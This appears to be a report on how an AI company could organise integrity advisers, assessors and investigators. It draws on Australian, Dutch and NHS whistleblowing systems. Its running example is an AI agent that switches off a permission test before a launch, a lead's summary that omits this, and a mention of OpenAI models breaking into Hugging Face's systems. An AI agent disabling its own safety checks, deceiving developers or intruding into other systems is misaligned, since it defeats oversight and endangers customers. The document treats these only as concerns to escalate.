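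Few cases reach an investigation. The University of Melbourne's *Research Integrity Report 2025* counts 2,498 instances of advice from central staff and 80 integrity concerns under review. In the same year, the university began two investigations into possible research misconduct. Most of the advice probably had nothing to do with suspected wrongdoing, since the count covers any question about responsible research. Even so, an organisation with a similar pattern would need many people who can advise and only a few who can investigate.

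### Keeping the roles apart

Advisers take no part in any later investigation, except as witnesses. By the time a complaint is made, the adviser has heard one side in private and may have helped the student decide what to put in it. The NHMRC's *Research Integrity Advisors* (2022) also tells advisers to keep a record of formal discussions. An investigation may later need that record as evidence, and an adviser who joined the Panel could then have to assess their own notes.

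The rules are looser in the middle of the process, where one person may be both Designated Officer and Assessment Officer in the same case. The Responsible Executive Officer must be somebody else. Charles Darwin University's *Designation for Research Integrity* (2024, updated March 2026) lists two people as both Designated Officer and Assessment Officer, and two others as Responsible Executive Officers. Combining the roles helps a small institution with few suitable staff, but the person who collected the facts then also decides, without a second opinion, whether they justify an investigation.

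The University of Wollongong's *Managing and Investigating Potential Breaches of the Research Code Procedure* is stricter. As far as possible, nobody holds more than one decision-making role in an investigation. Even when the roles are fully separated, the Designated Officer has a great deal of influence, because that officer frames the allegations, picks the Panel and recommends the outcome. An executive who approves the recommendation without reading the Panel's report therefore adds very little protection.

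The Australian Research Council has a similar weak point in how it decides what to do about findings that universities report to it. A Senior Research Integrity Officer makes the decision based on a committee's recommendation. The more junior Research Integrity Officer chairs that committee and also advises the senior officer directly.

Staff can consult an adviser outside their own department, faculty or campus. This helps when the local adviser is the suspected colleague's co-author, or when someone doesn't want to be seen visiting the local one. Advisers must withdraw if they have a financial interest in the matter or a working, supervisory or personal relationship with anyone involved, even if they discover the conflict partway through a case. A small institution can use advisers from elsewhere.

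The right to go elsewhere is especially useful when advisers are senior managers. According to UNSW's *Research Integrity Advisors*, its advisers are usually the deputy or associate deans for research in each faculty. They know the rules and people listen to them, but they may also have a stake in their faculty's research record. An AI company that made its heads of research the advisers would have the same problem.

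Dividing the roles does not make an investigation independent of the institution. Australian universities, for example, still investigate their own staff. In the Australian Academy of Science's *Action on Australian research integrity reform needed now* (2025), the academy's president, Chennupati Jagadish, said the current way of handling research misconduct was clearly not working. The academy wants a national body to take over investigations. In February, the NHMRC (2026) announced that it and the Australian Research Council would review the guidance on complaints.

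### Whether an adviser may keep a secret

The hardest choice in designing the adviser's role is what the adviser should do when a colleague asks for secrecy. The engineer who found the disabled test may want to talk it over with someone but not be ready for anyone else to know.

An Australian adviser cannot agree to this. Everyone involved in research has a duty to report potential breaches of the code, and the NHMRC's 2022 guide applies that duty to advisers as well. Advisers must explain the duty when someone first approaches them. The person can then give details, ask for general advice only or look for help elsewhere. Once a complaint is made, the institution must assess it even if the complainant no longer wants to pursue it.

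The University of Wollongong's *Research Integrity Advisors* offers staff confidential or anonymous advice, but warns that an adviser who learns the details of a potential breach must report it. To get around this, the university's procedure suggests that someone who wants no further action present the query as a hypothetical and leave out identifying details.

A duty to report means that a part-time volunteer is never the only person who knows about a serious danger, and doesn't have to judge how serious it is. But the people who are most afraid will say very little, and the organisation learns nothing from a hypothetical question if it isn't allowed to act on it. Hypothetical questions also work less well in an AI team than in a large university. If the engineer asks about "an agent that switches off a permission test", an adviser from the next team may know immediately which agent it is.

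Hoekstra and Talsma's *Introducing a New Key Player in Internal Whistleblowing Procedures* describes the role of Dutch confidential advisers, most of whom do this work alongside another job. They tell employees how to report, support them before and after they do so, and give management anonymised warnings about risks. They do not investigate or receive formal reports. They can keep a conversation private unless it reveals a criminal offence or malfeasance. In that case they must urge the employee to go to the police or the public prosecutor, and go themselves if the employee refuses, which would reveal the employee's identity.

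In January 2018, Hoekstra and Talsma surveyed 159 of these advisers. Half said they explained the limits of confidentiality at every first meeting, while 32% did not. About 15% had broken confidentiality at some point. Hoekstra and Talsma could not check whether their sample was representative, but the answers suggest that some employees learn about the exception only after they have said too much.

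An organisational ombuds is a neutral person outside the line of management who helps staff with problems informally, and usually offers the strongest confidentiality. By the profession's usual standards, an ombuds does not name visitors, takes no part in formal investigations, and breaks confidence without permission only when there appears to be an imminent risk of serious harm. The ombuds can tell executives about a trend, but telling an ombuds does not normally count as telling the company, so the engineer might go home believing that the company knows about the agent when nobody with power over the agent does.

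### De Graaf's study of Dutch advisers

The best evidence on what such advisers contribute comes from a study by Gjalt de Graaf of VU University Amsterdam. Hoekstra and Talsma build on this study. De Graaf interviewed 25 confidential integrity advisers from Dutch public organisations in spring 2012. That September, about 38,000 civil servants received a survey, and 7,543 completed it. The respondents included 137 advisers, who answered extra questions.

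De Graaf judged whether reporting worked by asking the 1,259 respondents who had reported suspected wrongdoing how satisfied they were with the way their organisation handled it. About 39% were satisfied and 51% were dissatisfied. Reporting to an adviser seemed to make little difference. Of the 112 people who had told an adviser, 43% were satisfied, compared with 40% of the 803 who had told their supervisor. Among the 78 who had gone to an integrity bureau or coordinator, the nearest equivalent to a central office, 63% were satisfied.

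These figures favour a specialist office, but not conclusively. People chose whom to tell, so the bureaus may have received clearer cases, and organisations with a bureau may take integrity more seriously in other ways. Satisfaction is also a rough measure, because someone whose suspicion turned out to be wrong may resent a sound investigation.

Advisers spent most of their time listening and helping people think, and far less time passing on reports. De Graaf concluded that they are most useful as sounding boards. An adviser who only accompanies an employee to the right office can stay on the employee's side throughout, but one who officially receives reports also owes loyalty to the organisation. Yet 61% of the advisers surveyed said they were an official reporting point, and only 39% thought their organisation made clear how they differed from its other reporting points.

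Most advisers wanted to handle harassment and other integrity problems together, because employees often cannot tell which kind of problem they have and may give up if someone sends them elsewhere. For the same reason, an AI company should let the engineer speak to an adviser before anyone decides whether the concern is about the agent, the lead or a disagreement over the test.

The conclusion about sounding boards is based largely on what advisers said about their own work. De Graaf did not compare organisations where advisers must pass concerns on with those where they may stay silent. The study therefore supports separating advice from formal reporting, but it does not show how much an adviser should keep secret.

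### A limited duty to pass information on

An AI company has reason to depart from both the Australian and Dutch rules. A student who suspects fraud in a published paper can often take a week to think it over, but an AI agent with access to live customer systems keeps running during that week, and what it does may be dangerous without being a crime. But if advisers had to report every possible breach of a safety rule, few engineers would tell them anything early on.

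A reasonable compromise is a short published list of concerns that an adviser must pass on within the same day. It could cover an immediate danger to people, a model that deceives its developer or evades control, any other possible critical safety incident under SB 53, continuing unauthorised access to systems or model weights, and a serious risk that someone will destroy evidence. The adviser would keep everything else confidential until the colleague agrees to take it further. The company's lawyers would need to add whatever local law requires.

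The adviser can also separate what the model did from what people did. In the engineer's case, the agent disabled a safety check and may do it again, so the adviser tells the incident team about the agent that day, without naming the engineer. The engineer can take a few days to decide whether to report the lead's misleading summary, unless the launch is so close that waiting would put customers at risk.

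In a small team, colleagues may recognize the engineer even without a name, so the adviser should explain this, and the exceptions, before hearing any details. A company could also pay for an ombuds or an outside adviser who can promise more confidentiality, as long as it tells staff that talking to this person does not count as notifying the company and may not count as a protected disclosure under California law.

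### A ladder for an AI company

The Australian roles translate into five grades, each with more authority than the one before. The lowest, the information point, has no exact Australian counterpart. This person knows where each kind of concern should go but takes no case details. The grade suits volunteers who have little time, and every manager needs at least the same training. In de Graaf's survey, nearly two-thirds of the people who reported wrongdoing told their supervisor. Yet about three-quarters of the supervisors who answered questions about receiving such reports had not been specifically prepared for it.

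The assessor does the work of both the Assessment Officer and the Designated Officer up to the decision to investigate. A large company could split this work between two people, and someone from the central office should at least check every decision to close a serious case. The central office, not the assessor, then appoints the investigator, so that no one person has as much influence as an Australian Designated Officer.

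The table shows one way to divide the roles. Its columns on authority and access largely follow the Australian guides, and its confidentiality rules follow the compromise above.

| Grade | Authority | Access to logs and model records | Limits of confidentiality | Training | Duty to pass information on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information point | Explains the channels; takes no case details | None | Promises no secrecy and stops people before they give details | Short briefing on the channels and emergency contacts | Immediate dangers that someone mentions anyway |
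| Adviser | Discusses the concern and the options; may not judge it, investigate or contact the accused person | Only what the colleague has a right to show | Keeps names and details private, apart from the published exceptions | Safety rules, AI incidents, reporting law, listening, note-keeping; regular refreshers | Listed dangers on the same day, without the name if possible; anything else only with consent |
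| Assessor | Gathers first facts and decides whether to investigate; makes no finding against anyone | Can order staff to preserve records; read access to those relevant to the report | Shares details only with people who need them for the case | Securing evidence, reading agent logs, spotting conflicts of interest | Every decision to the central office; live model risks to the incident team at once |
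| Investigator | Interviews people, collects evidence and makes findings of fact within written terms | All relevant logs, messages, test results and model versions | Must tell the accused person enough to answer the allegations | Interviewing, fair procedure, AI evidence; expert help where needed | All findings to the decision maker; new allegations to the central office |
| Decision maker | Decides whether someone broke a rule and what the company will do | The report and the evidence behind it; no private searches | Tells both sides the outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow | Weighing evidence, safety rules, employment law | Corrections to the teams concerned; legally required reports to authorities |

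A company also needs someone like the Review Officer, who has had no part in the case, to check whether the procedure was fair. A small company could use an outside lawyer.

The ladder is for allegations about people, and the response to model misbehaviour should not have to wait for a case to move up it. The NHMRC's 2018 guide similarly requires institutions to act immediately to reduce the risk when research could harm people, animals or the environment, whatever stage the complaint has reached. For an AI company, this means that anyone on the ladder can call the incident team, which can cut the agent's permissions before an assessor opens the file.

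The same guide does not count honest differences in judgement as research misconduct. Likewise, if the assessor finds only a disagreement about safety, the case should leave the misconduct process and go to an independent technical reviewer.

Titles affect whether staff understand who does what. Barnett, Borg and colleagues (2023) tried to contact every research integrity adviser in Australia for *Is requiring Research Integrity Advisors a useful policy for improving research integrity?*. One institution believed it needed no advisers because it had Research Integrity Officers, and another supplied the names of its research ethics officers. Eight people listed as advisers by their universities replied that they were not advisers, and at least one learned of the appointment from the researchers' email. An AI company that has "safety champions", "integrity partners" and "responsible AI leads"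 can expect worse confusion. With titles like "confidential adviser" and "investigator", an engineer can at least tell what each person does.

### What goes wrong when roles mix

The Australian Research Integrity Committee's *Annual Report to the Sector, 2024-25* (2026) shows that people confuse the roles even when a national guide separates them. When someone complains about how an institution handled a case, the committee reviews the process. The most common faults it found included confusion between the Designated Officer, the Assessment Officer and the Responsible Executive Officer, and failure to manage conflicts of interest. The committee received 19 new requests that year and completed four reviews, so its list covers a few disputed cases and can't be used to estimate how often the system fails.

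Another common fault was preliminary assessments that seemed to reach definite findings. In the engineer's case, an assessor might see in the logs that the lead opened the page with the failed test an hour before writing the summary, and report that the lead "concealed" it. But the lead may have looked at something else on the page, and has not yet seen a formal allegation or had a proper chance to answer one. An investigator who starts with a report containing the word "concealed" may look mainly for confirmation, and the lead will have good grounds to challenge the outcome. The assessor should write only that the logs show the lead opened the page, and that a deliberate omission would breach the launch rules.

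Advisers can overstep too. In de Graaf's survey, 45 of the 137 confidential advisers thought that investigating wrongdoing was part of their job, although Dutch lawmakers had not intended this. Suppose the engineer's adviser is one of them and, meaning well, asks the lead why the test was off. The lead now knows that someone has been talking, can probably guess who, and has time to rewrite the summary or delete messages before anyone secures them. If the adviser also searches a team chat without permission, the company may face a privacy complaint against its own officer. Advisers need a plain rule against checking whether a story is true. If they fear that evidence will disappear, they should call an assessor, who has the authority to preserve it.

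It is also risky to let an adviser judge a case later. None of the Australian or Dutch sources describes a case of this, but it could easily happen in a company where a few trusted people hold several posts. For example, the adviser might tell the engineer in March that the summary "sounds like a cover-up", join the launch team's management in April, and receive the investigator's report in May as the decision maker. If the adviser finds against the lead, the lead can say that the decision was made in March. If the adviser clears the lead, the engineer will wonder how the adviser used their private conversation, including any doubts the engineer admitted to. The company can prevent this by having the central office check the case register for earlier involvement before it appoints anyone to a case. For confidential conversations that never reached the register, the company has to rely on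 the adviser to step aside, which the adviser can do without revealing what anyone said.

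## Appointing officers and giving them enough time

The best evidence on appointing officers and giving them enough time comes from the Freedom to Speak Up Guardians of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, probably the largest network of local officers studied. Their job is closest to the adviser's. Guardians listen to colleagues, explain their options, pass concerns on and check that somebody responds, but they are not supposed to investigate.

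### How the network began and grew

The role came out of a scandal at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. (A trust runs a group of hospitals or other health services.) A public inquiry into care there between 2005 and 2009 found that patients had suffered avoidably and that the trust's board had not listened to staff who warned about it. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the inquiry, then reviewed how the whole NHS treated staff who raised concerns. According to the Health Foundation's *'Freedom to speak up' review*, he took evidence from over 600 people and 19,000 online surveys. In 2015 he proposed a guardian for every trust, and the government told trusts to name one by October 2016.

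Francis wanted guardians to be independent, to have access to anyone in the organisation and to have "dedicated time to perform this role". But the government left the details to each trust and gave trusts no extra money for the guardians.

The National Guardian's Office trained and supported the guardians. Its *Annual Report* (2026) describes growth from 200 guardians in NHS trusts in 2017 to 1,519 guardians in 820 organisations by March 2026. Only 417 of these guardians work in NHS trusts. Most of the others work in private healthcare companies, family doctors' practices and hospices.

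The number of cases also grew, from 7,087 in 2017/18 to a peak of 38,158 in 2024/25, then fell to 37,770 in 2025/26. The table gives selected years from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data*. One case can fall into several categories, and the last column covers only people who gave feedback.

| Year | Cases | Patient safety or quality | Bullying or harassment | Anonymous | Reported retaliation | Would speak up again |
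|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 32.0% | 45.2% | 17.7% | 5.1% | No figure |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 23.0% | 35.9% | 12.6% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 19.4% | 21.8% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 17.8% | 18.4% | 11.6% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 17.5% | 17.2% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

The growth shows that staff will use such a network once it exists, but it is weak evidence of whether hospitals became safer or more open. More organisations joined over the period, and guardians counted cases differently. National guidance was to record each person who spoke up as a separate case, but one guardian recorded ten or twelve people with the same complaint as a single case, and others left out anything they only referred elsewhere.

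Staff also doubt that speaking up leads to action. In the 2025 NHS Staff Survey, 71.1% of workers felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% trusted their organisation to act on them.

### What people bring to guardians

The government introduced guardians for whistleblowers who had seen serious wrongdoing and had nowhere to report it. For *Uncovering, creating or constructing problems?*, Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2020) interviewed 51 people between July 2017 and January 2018, including ten guardians as well as managers, clinicians, regulators and policymakers. They found that guardians seldom met such whistleblowers.

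Managers tended to want guardians to have a narrow role, directing people to the right office and stepping in when the usual channels had failed. Some worried that an eager guardian would go looking for problems. The guardians found this narrow role hard to carry out because the concerns they heard often had no obvious right office. Many seemed at first to be about a difficult colleague or an unfair manager, but some of these turned out to involve poor training or a badly run ward, with consequences for patients.

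Martin and colleagues concluded that guardians were most useful in helping people with vague, lower-level worries work out what the problem was and what to do about it. This fits de Graaf's finding that Dutch advisers served mainly as sounding boards. Martin and colleagues' evidence came from a small number of guardians in the network's first two years, but later case data are consistent with their conclusion. In 2025/26, 41.3% of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, more than twice the share that involved patient safety.

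The engineer who found the disabled test might start with a complaint of this kind, perhaps that the team lead has stopped listening in meetings. The officer may learn about the agent by asking what the lead stopped listening to, but will send the engineer to HR if they hear only a personality clash. Officers therefore need time for a long first conversation and enough knowledge to recognise a safety problem mentioned in passing.

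Helping someone make sense of a worry can easily turn into investigating it. One guardian told the researchers that she was not supposed to investigate, but was so curious about a ward that she went and talked to the matron for over an hour. The matron was defensive at first, then shared concerns of her own. In a misconduct case, the same visit could have warned the person under suspicion, so an AI company's advisers should question only the colleague who comes to them.

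### How little time guardians had

Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) carried out the most detailed study of the network, *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'*. Starting in October 2018, they held telephone interviews with 87 guardians from nearly half of England's acute hospital and mental health trusts. They then spent three months in each of six trusts, interviewing 109 people and observing guardians' work for about 240 hours.

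They found so much variation that they considered "guardian" an umbrella term for several different jobs. Eleven of the 87 worked full-time as guardians. Forty-four had one day a week or less for the role, and some of those had no set time. Fifty-nine did the work alongside another job, such as nursing or human resources. Some were newly qualified professionals, while others were directors earning more than £100,000.

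About three in five guardians said they could meet all or most of the role's requirements in the time they had. This included 24 of the 44 who had a day a week or less, and 12 of the 15 who had four or five days. The guardians were rating their own work, and many of them were coping by working unpaid hours or by taking time from their other job, which left colleagues to cover for them. One guardian with a day a week said, "I end up doing two jobs badly", and another was resigning because clinical work had to come first.

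When guardians ran short of time, they dealt only with people who had already come to them. They stopped visiting wards and stopped comparing concerns with other evidence, such as incident reports and staff turnover, which might have revealed a pattern. Some avoided publicising the role because they could not have handled more cases. A company with overstretched officers could therefore receive few reports and wrongly conclude that it has few problems.

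Small practical failings also did harm. One guardian waited months for permission to print leaflets. Another had no private room and decided to resign after hearing a colleague's concern outside in the rain. But having an office does not always help. A third guardian turned down a room on the executive corridor because junior staff would never have gone there.

Many guardians found the work lonely and distressing. People came to them upset, sometimes several in a row, and confidentiality prevented the guardians from talking about these conversations afterwards. They described sleeplessness and migraines, and one would have left if the trust had not provided a therapist. Jones and colleagues recommended that trusts consider, as a minimum, a full-time post with a budget, a suitable place to work, psychological support and a standard national system for recording concerns.

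About a third of the guardians the researchers contacted took part in the study, and they may have been keener on the role than the rest. The guardians' jobs also differed too much for the researchers to compare how well different kinds of guardian worked. The researchers could show that guardians who lacked time left some work undone, but not how many more problems a full-time guardian would have caught.

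Conditions have improved since then, but not everywhere. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) noted that trusts were appointing more full-time guardians. In the survey behind the Office's *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025), many guardians still lacked enough protected time, though most would recommend the job.

### Losing the national office

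Guardians could get help from outside their own trust. In its last full year, the National Guardian's Office had 44 trained mentors and took 184 support calls. The largest share of calls, 37%, came from guardians who wanted help with the role itself, often because their leaders gave them little support or too few protected hours.

That arrangement has now changed. A government-commissioned review in July 2025 recommended closing the office. The NHSBT's *FTSU Annual Report* (2025), a board paper from the national blood and transplant service, gives the closure date as March 2026, which the office later moved to June 2026. NHS England was to take over some of its functions and local organisations the rest. The guardians remain because the standard NHS contract still requires them in 2026/27. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, is to assess whether they have adequate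 resources.

It is too early to know how guardians will fare under the new arrangements. In *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026), a submission to NHS England based on a survey of guardians' wellbeing, Gowpen asked for guardians to have supervision from outside their employers, because meetings with internal managers were neither independent nor safe enough for them to speak frankly.

An AI company's officers would start without a national office to support them. The company's central office could train them and answer most questions, but it works for the same company, and officers who are refused time or put under pressure may need to complain about it. The company could pay an outside supervisor, bound by confidentiality, to meet officers every month or two. Several AI companies could also share a mentoring scheme in which officers discuss the role without revealing cases or research.

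### From hospitals to AI companies

The most useful lesson from hospitals for an AI company is that officers need enough time for the role. Listening to an anxious colleague takes just as long in an AI company, and a part-time officer with a demanding main job will face the same conflict between the two roles. The conflict may be worse in an AI team, because engineers have the least time to spare in the weeks before a launch, when concerns about disabled tests and missing results are most likely to come up.

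Staff at an AI company will probably also bring officers a mix of technical worries, complaints about managers and concerns they cannot yet put into words. An officer who expects only reports of rogue agents and falsified test results would be poorly prepared.

The position of guardians inside their organisations is harder to copy. Most guardians in the Jones study worked for trusts with thousands of staff and served the whole organisation. They were much closer to a company-wide adviser than to a local officer in a team of engineers, so the NHS evidence is of little help in predicting what happens when an officer works alongside the staff who raise concerns.

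Trusts also have "champions", who are closer to team-level officers. These volunteers tell colleagues about the guardian and help them contact the guardian. The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust has 16 champions for more than 17,000 staff. The trust says its champion for buildings and support services reached porters whose concerns nobody had heard before, and that doctors, who had seldom used the service, now use it more often. This is the trust's own account and has no comparison group, but it gives AI companies some reason to try volunteers in groups that rarely report anything.

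Hospitals also work under outside pressure that AI companies mostly lack. Their contract requires a guardian, and an inspector can ask whether the guardian has enough time. An AI company can set up a network of officers voluntarily, then cut their hours in the next budget without telling anyone. Restricted projects can also keep an AI company's officer from seeing the evidence, and hospitals have little like them.

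We also can't predict the number of AI safety concerns from patient safety cases. Nurses see patients every day and can often tell when one has been harmed, whereas engineers may have only a strange line in a log, and the harm may be months away or may never happen.

### Choosing the officers

Trusts chose 54 of the 87 guardians in the Jones study through a formal competition. The other 33 got the role through a closed process, often after a senior manager approached them. One director of nursing learned on her second day at work that she was also the guardian. None of the people who got the role unexpectedly like this were given any time for it.

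A closed appointment is especially risky in an AI team, where a lead could pick a reliable friend. Electing officers would take that choice away from the lead and might increase trust, but the most popular person in a team of eight may also be the lead's friend, and a losing candidate still has to work with everyone who voted. Some trusts gave staff a say without an election by asking what kind of guardian they wanted. In each case, staff chose a full-time post open to outsiders and filled by interview, and an outsider got the job.

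An AI company could invite applications openly, put ordinary staff on the interview panel and have the central office make the appointment. Before confirming an appointment, the central office should let colleagues object in private, since they may know about a friendship or past dispute that the panel is unaware of. Only people willing to serve should be appointed, and anyone who takes on confidential cases needs paid time to handle them.

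Seniority helps an officer deal with managers but makes junior staff more reluctant to come forward. One senior guardian in the study had no trouble getting answers from managers, but knew that some people found the guardian too senior to approach. In an AI company, an experienced engineer who manages nobody would often be a good choice, because they have technical standing but don't control anyone's pay or promotion. The company can make up for their lack of rank by giving officers a written right to an answer from any manager within a fixed time.

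Technical skill matters most in teams that train models, run agents or test safety. Guardians who were also clinicians said their clinical background gave them credibility when colleagues raised clinical concerns. An officer for the engineer's team should know what an automated check does and why an agent might switch one off, but does not need to be the best engineer available. A short course can teach the names of the company's safety tests more easily than it can teach patience and discretion.

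There is less evidence on how long officers should serve. A year is too short for someone who sees only a few cases, while an officer who stays for ten years may become tired or too close to management. A sensible starting point seems to be three-year terms, renewable once and staggered so that a site never loses all its experienced officers at once. Some officers will leave before their terms end. In the year to March 2026, the National Guardian's Office removed 304 guardians from its register because they had left the role or missed required training, about one for every five who remained.

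When an officer leaves, the company has to decide what happens to open cases and private notes. The guidance on this in the National Guardian's Office's *Recruitment framework* page treats confidentiality as essential to trust in the process. An AI company's officer should ask each colleague whether a successor may see the notes. The officer should hand over material without asking only if the company must keep it or it concerns a continuing danger.

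New guardians complete seven online modules within a month of appointment and then discuss what they have learned with an experienced mentor. They also take a refresher every year. The 2025 refresher covered difficult behaviour and included a film of a guardian calmly challenging a manager. An AI company can train its officers the same way, with modules on its own safety rules, reporting deadlines and model incidents, but they will also need practice. They could rehearse invented cases twice a year, such as one in which an engineer mentions a disabled test only at the end of a conversation about a rude colleague.

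### How many officers and how many hours

The number of officers a company needs depends partly on how many reports it can expect. NAVEX, the compliance software company that has supplied Anthropic's anonymous reporting tool, publishes a yearly benchmark. According to Ervine (2026), in *Whistleblowing*, the median organisation in NAVEX's database received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about 83 reports a year.

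Fifty officers would each see fewer than two reports a year, while ten would each see about eight. With more officers, staff are more likely to know one, but each officer gets less practice.

The benchmark is only a rough guide. It comes from 4,052 organisations in a hotline vendor's database, and these organisations may take reporting more seriously than others do. It also counts reports of every kind, from expenses to harassment. Patient safety is involved in 17.5% of NHS guardians' cases. If the same share of the 83 reports concerned safety, there would be 14 or 15 safety reports a year, and each of the ten officers would handle one or two. Nobody knows whether that share applies to an AI company, but even if it were much higher, fifty officers would each get very little experience of safety cases.

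Some of the 83 reports would go to managers or the hotline instead of local officers. But officers also get practice from conversations that never become reports, and there can be far more of these.

The NHS has a similar split between busy and quiet guardians. In 2025/26, NHS trusts had 33,609 cases and 417 registered guardians, an average of about 81 cases each. The 1,102 guardians in other organisations averaged fewer than four. Individual caseloads vary widely, but these averages suggest that an officer in a small organisation can get very little practice, even within a large national network.

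A company can estimate officers' time in the same way. Suppose every report goes through a local officer and takes ten hours, including conversations, notes and follow-up. Each officer also spends two hours a week visiting teams and talking informally, and three eight-hour days a year on training. The table is based on a working year of 46 weeks at 37.5 hours. All these figures except the benchmark are assumptions that a company should replace with its own.

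| Officers | Colleagues per officer | Reports per officer each year | Hours per officer each week | Total cost in full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 200 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 16.5 | 6.1 | 0.8 |

Fifty officers cost about three times as much as ten to handle the same number of reports, because each officer needs training and time to stay visible. The cost estimate for the smallest network is low partly because it assumes that an officer with 1,000 colleagues spends the same two hours a week getting to know them as an officer with 100.

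For this company, ten advisers with at least half a day a week each would be a reasonable start. Thirty or forty volunteers could act as information points in the remaining teams, much as champions do in the NHS. Their rare practice would matter less because they don't take case details. Advisers in the most technical teams may need a full day a week, and a company with several sites may need more advisers than the number of reports alone would justify. At least one full-time adviser in the central office could take over when a local officer is ill, has a conflict of interest or is busy with a launch.

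The company should put each officer's protected hours in writing and reduce their ordinary targets to match. An officer who is promised half a day a week but keeps a full engineering workload has no protected time in practice. If the central office pays the officer's team for the lost time, the team lead has less reason to resent it.

Officers should also log their hours during the first year, without naming cases, so that the company can correct its estimate. Some trusts badly misjudged the workload. Senior managers told one guardian in the Jones study to expect only one or two concerns a year, but the guardian received far more.

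## Taking a concern and deciding where it goes

Most concerns reach a local officer in conversation, often before the colleague has decided whether to complain. The officer may hear something they cannot keep private if they let the colleague give details too soon. If the officer writes nothing down, the company may never learn that anyone was worried.

### The first conversation

Suppose the engineer who found the disabled test asks an officer from a neighbouring team for an hour on Monday morning, four days before the launch review. Before the engineer gives any details, the officer takes about a minute to explain that the conversation is private unless it touches one of the dangers on the company's published list, and shows the engineer the list. If the engineer isn't sure whether the worry is on the list, they can ask in general terms or leave without having revealed anything.

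Next, before asking what happened, the officer checks for a conflict of interest by asking which team and system the concern involves and whose actions are in question. Under the NHMRC guide, even a perceived conflict rules an adviser out. An officer may feel sure that a friendship with the team lead won't affect their judgment, but the engineer would reasonably doubt it. An officer with a conflict stops there, suggests another officer and keeps what they have heard to themselves.

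The officer can now ask what the engineer saw and when. People seldom give this account in order. NAVEX warns that employees may raise a different issue because they are afraid to name the real one, mention a serious matter in the middle of a stream of complaints, or bring a box of evidence that is only half relevant. Debevoise advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, since an otherwise baseless complaint can contain one legitimate concern. But OpenAI warns staff that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague, so whether anyone looks into the matter may depend on the officer drawing out the specifics.

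Simple questions work best. What did you see yourself, and what did somebody tell you? When was that? Which agent was it? Is it still happening? Who else knows? What happens if nobody acts this week? The engineer saw the change that switched off the test and the summary that left it out, but only suspects that the lead meant to hide the change. The engineer doesn't have to work out which rule the lead may have broken. Neither do complainants in Australia, where the NHMRC's guide allows institutions to help them make the complaint.

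Staff who are worried often start collecting evidence, which can get them into trouble. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include exfiltrating internal information and taking documents outside its computer systems, unless the law protects this. An engineer who emailed agent logs to a personal account could therefore face a separate misconduct case. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI also asked staff not to investigate concerns themselves, because doing so could compromise the company's investigation.

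The officer should instead ask the engineer to leave the evidence where it is and write down how to find it, including the identifier of the change and the time of the summary. If someone might delete the records, or a system will delete them automatically, the officer calls an assessor, who can order staff to preserve them. The order should cover all the agent logs and review documents for the launch, because the team could infer almost exactly what the engineer had said from an order that named only the permission test.

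Before they part, the officer and the engineer agree on who will do what and when they will speak again. "Leave it with me" is a bad ending because each may think the other is going to file a report. The officer must also not tell the engineer to keep the matter inside the company. Debevoise notes that a federal rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible securities law violation.

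The officer writes the note while the engineer is still in the room and reads it back to them. The note should separate what the engineer saw from what the engineer suspects. It should also include the agreed next step and confirm that the officer explained the limits of confidentiality. If they decide to do nothing for now, the officer should record why. Officers should assume that outsiders may one day read their notes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems this summer, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

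### When a concern becomes a report

So far the engineer has raised only a concern, so the company's deadlines for answering a report have not started. How a company distinguishes a concern from a report affects how freely people talk and how much the company finds out.

Under Anthropic's February 2026 reporting policy, an informal conversation about a possible breach does not trigger an investigation until someone files a report or a senior leader confirms having filed one.

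This makes it easier for staff to speak early. The engineer can ask, without setting off an inquiry into the lead, whether launch summaries normally list disabled tests. If another document lists them, nobody has been accused and the engineer has lost nothing by asking. Many worries probably end this way, and staff would raise fewer of them if every question opened a case.

The engineer may describe the whole problem to a senior leader and go home thinking that the company is dealing with it. But the leader may forget, or may want the launch to go ahead. If the agent later damages a customer's systems, the company may have no record that anyone warned it. The rule that the leader must confirm filing a report helps, because an engineer who knows the rule can treat silence as a sign that no report exists. However, a nervous employee then has to chase a senior leader for an answer.

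A company that counts only reports made through its hotline and web forms probably misses a large share of what staff tell their managers. In NAVEX's 2025 benchmark, organisations that tracked every way of reporting, including reports to managers, recorded an average of 2.21 reports per 100 employees. Organisations that tracked only telephone hotlines and web forms recorded 1.04. In a company of 5,000, that is about 110 reports a year compared with 52. Some of the gap may reflect differences in how the two groups of organisations are run, and NAVEX sells software for recording reports.

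NAVEX says that some managers fail to pass reports on because they don't recognise them as reports, some because they want to keep the problem quiet, and some because they fear the same retaliation as their staff. It suggests giving managers a simple form and a firm duty to use it, while telling employees that they can always go to compliance directly. If a manager doesn't pass a report on and the employee then goes to compliance, the company learns about both the problem and the manager's failure to report it.

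An AI company could apply different rules to managers and advisers. Telling a manager about model misbehaviour or a possible breach of a safety rule should count as a report, and the manager should have one working day to file it. The deadline would then have run from the engineer's first conversation with the team lead. If the lead filed nothing, an investigator could establish that failure without proving what the lead intended when writing the summary.

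Advisers need a looser rule, because people come to them to think aloud. At the end of each conversation, the adviser can ask whether the colleague wants to make a report, then give them a short note with either a case number or the sentence "You have not made a report." The note can be on paper if the colleague worries about who can read their messages. If the concern is not on the list of dangers and the colleague does not want to report it, the adviser respects that and asks again on an agreed date.

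### OpenAI's two procedures

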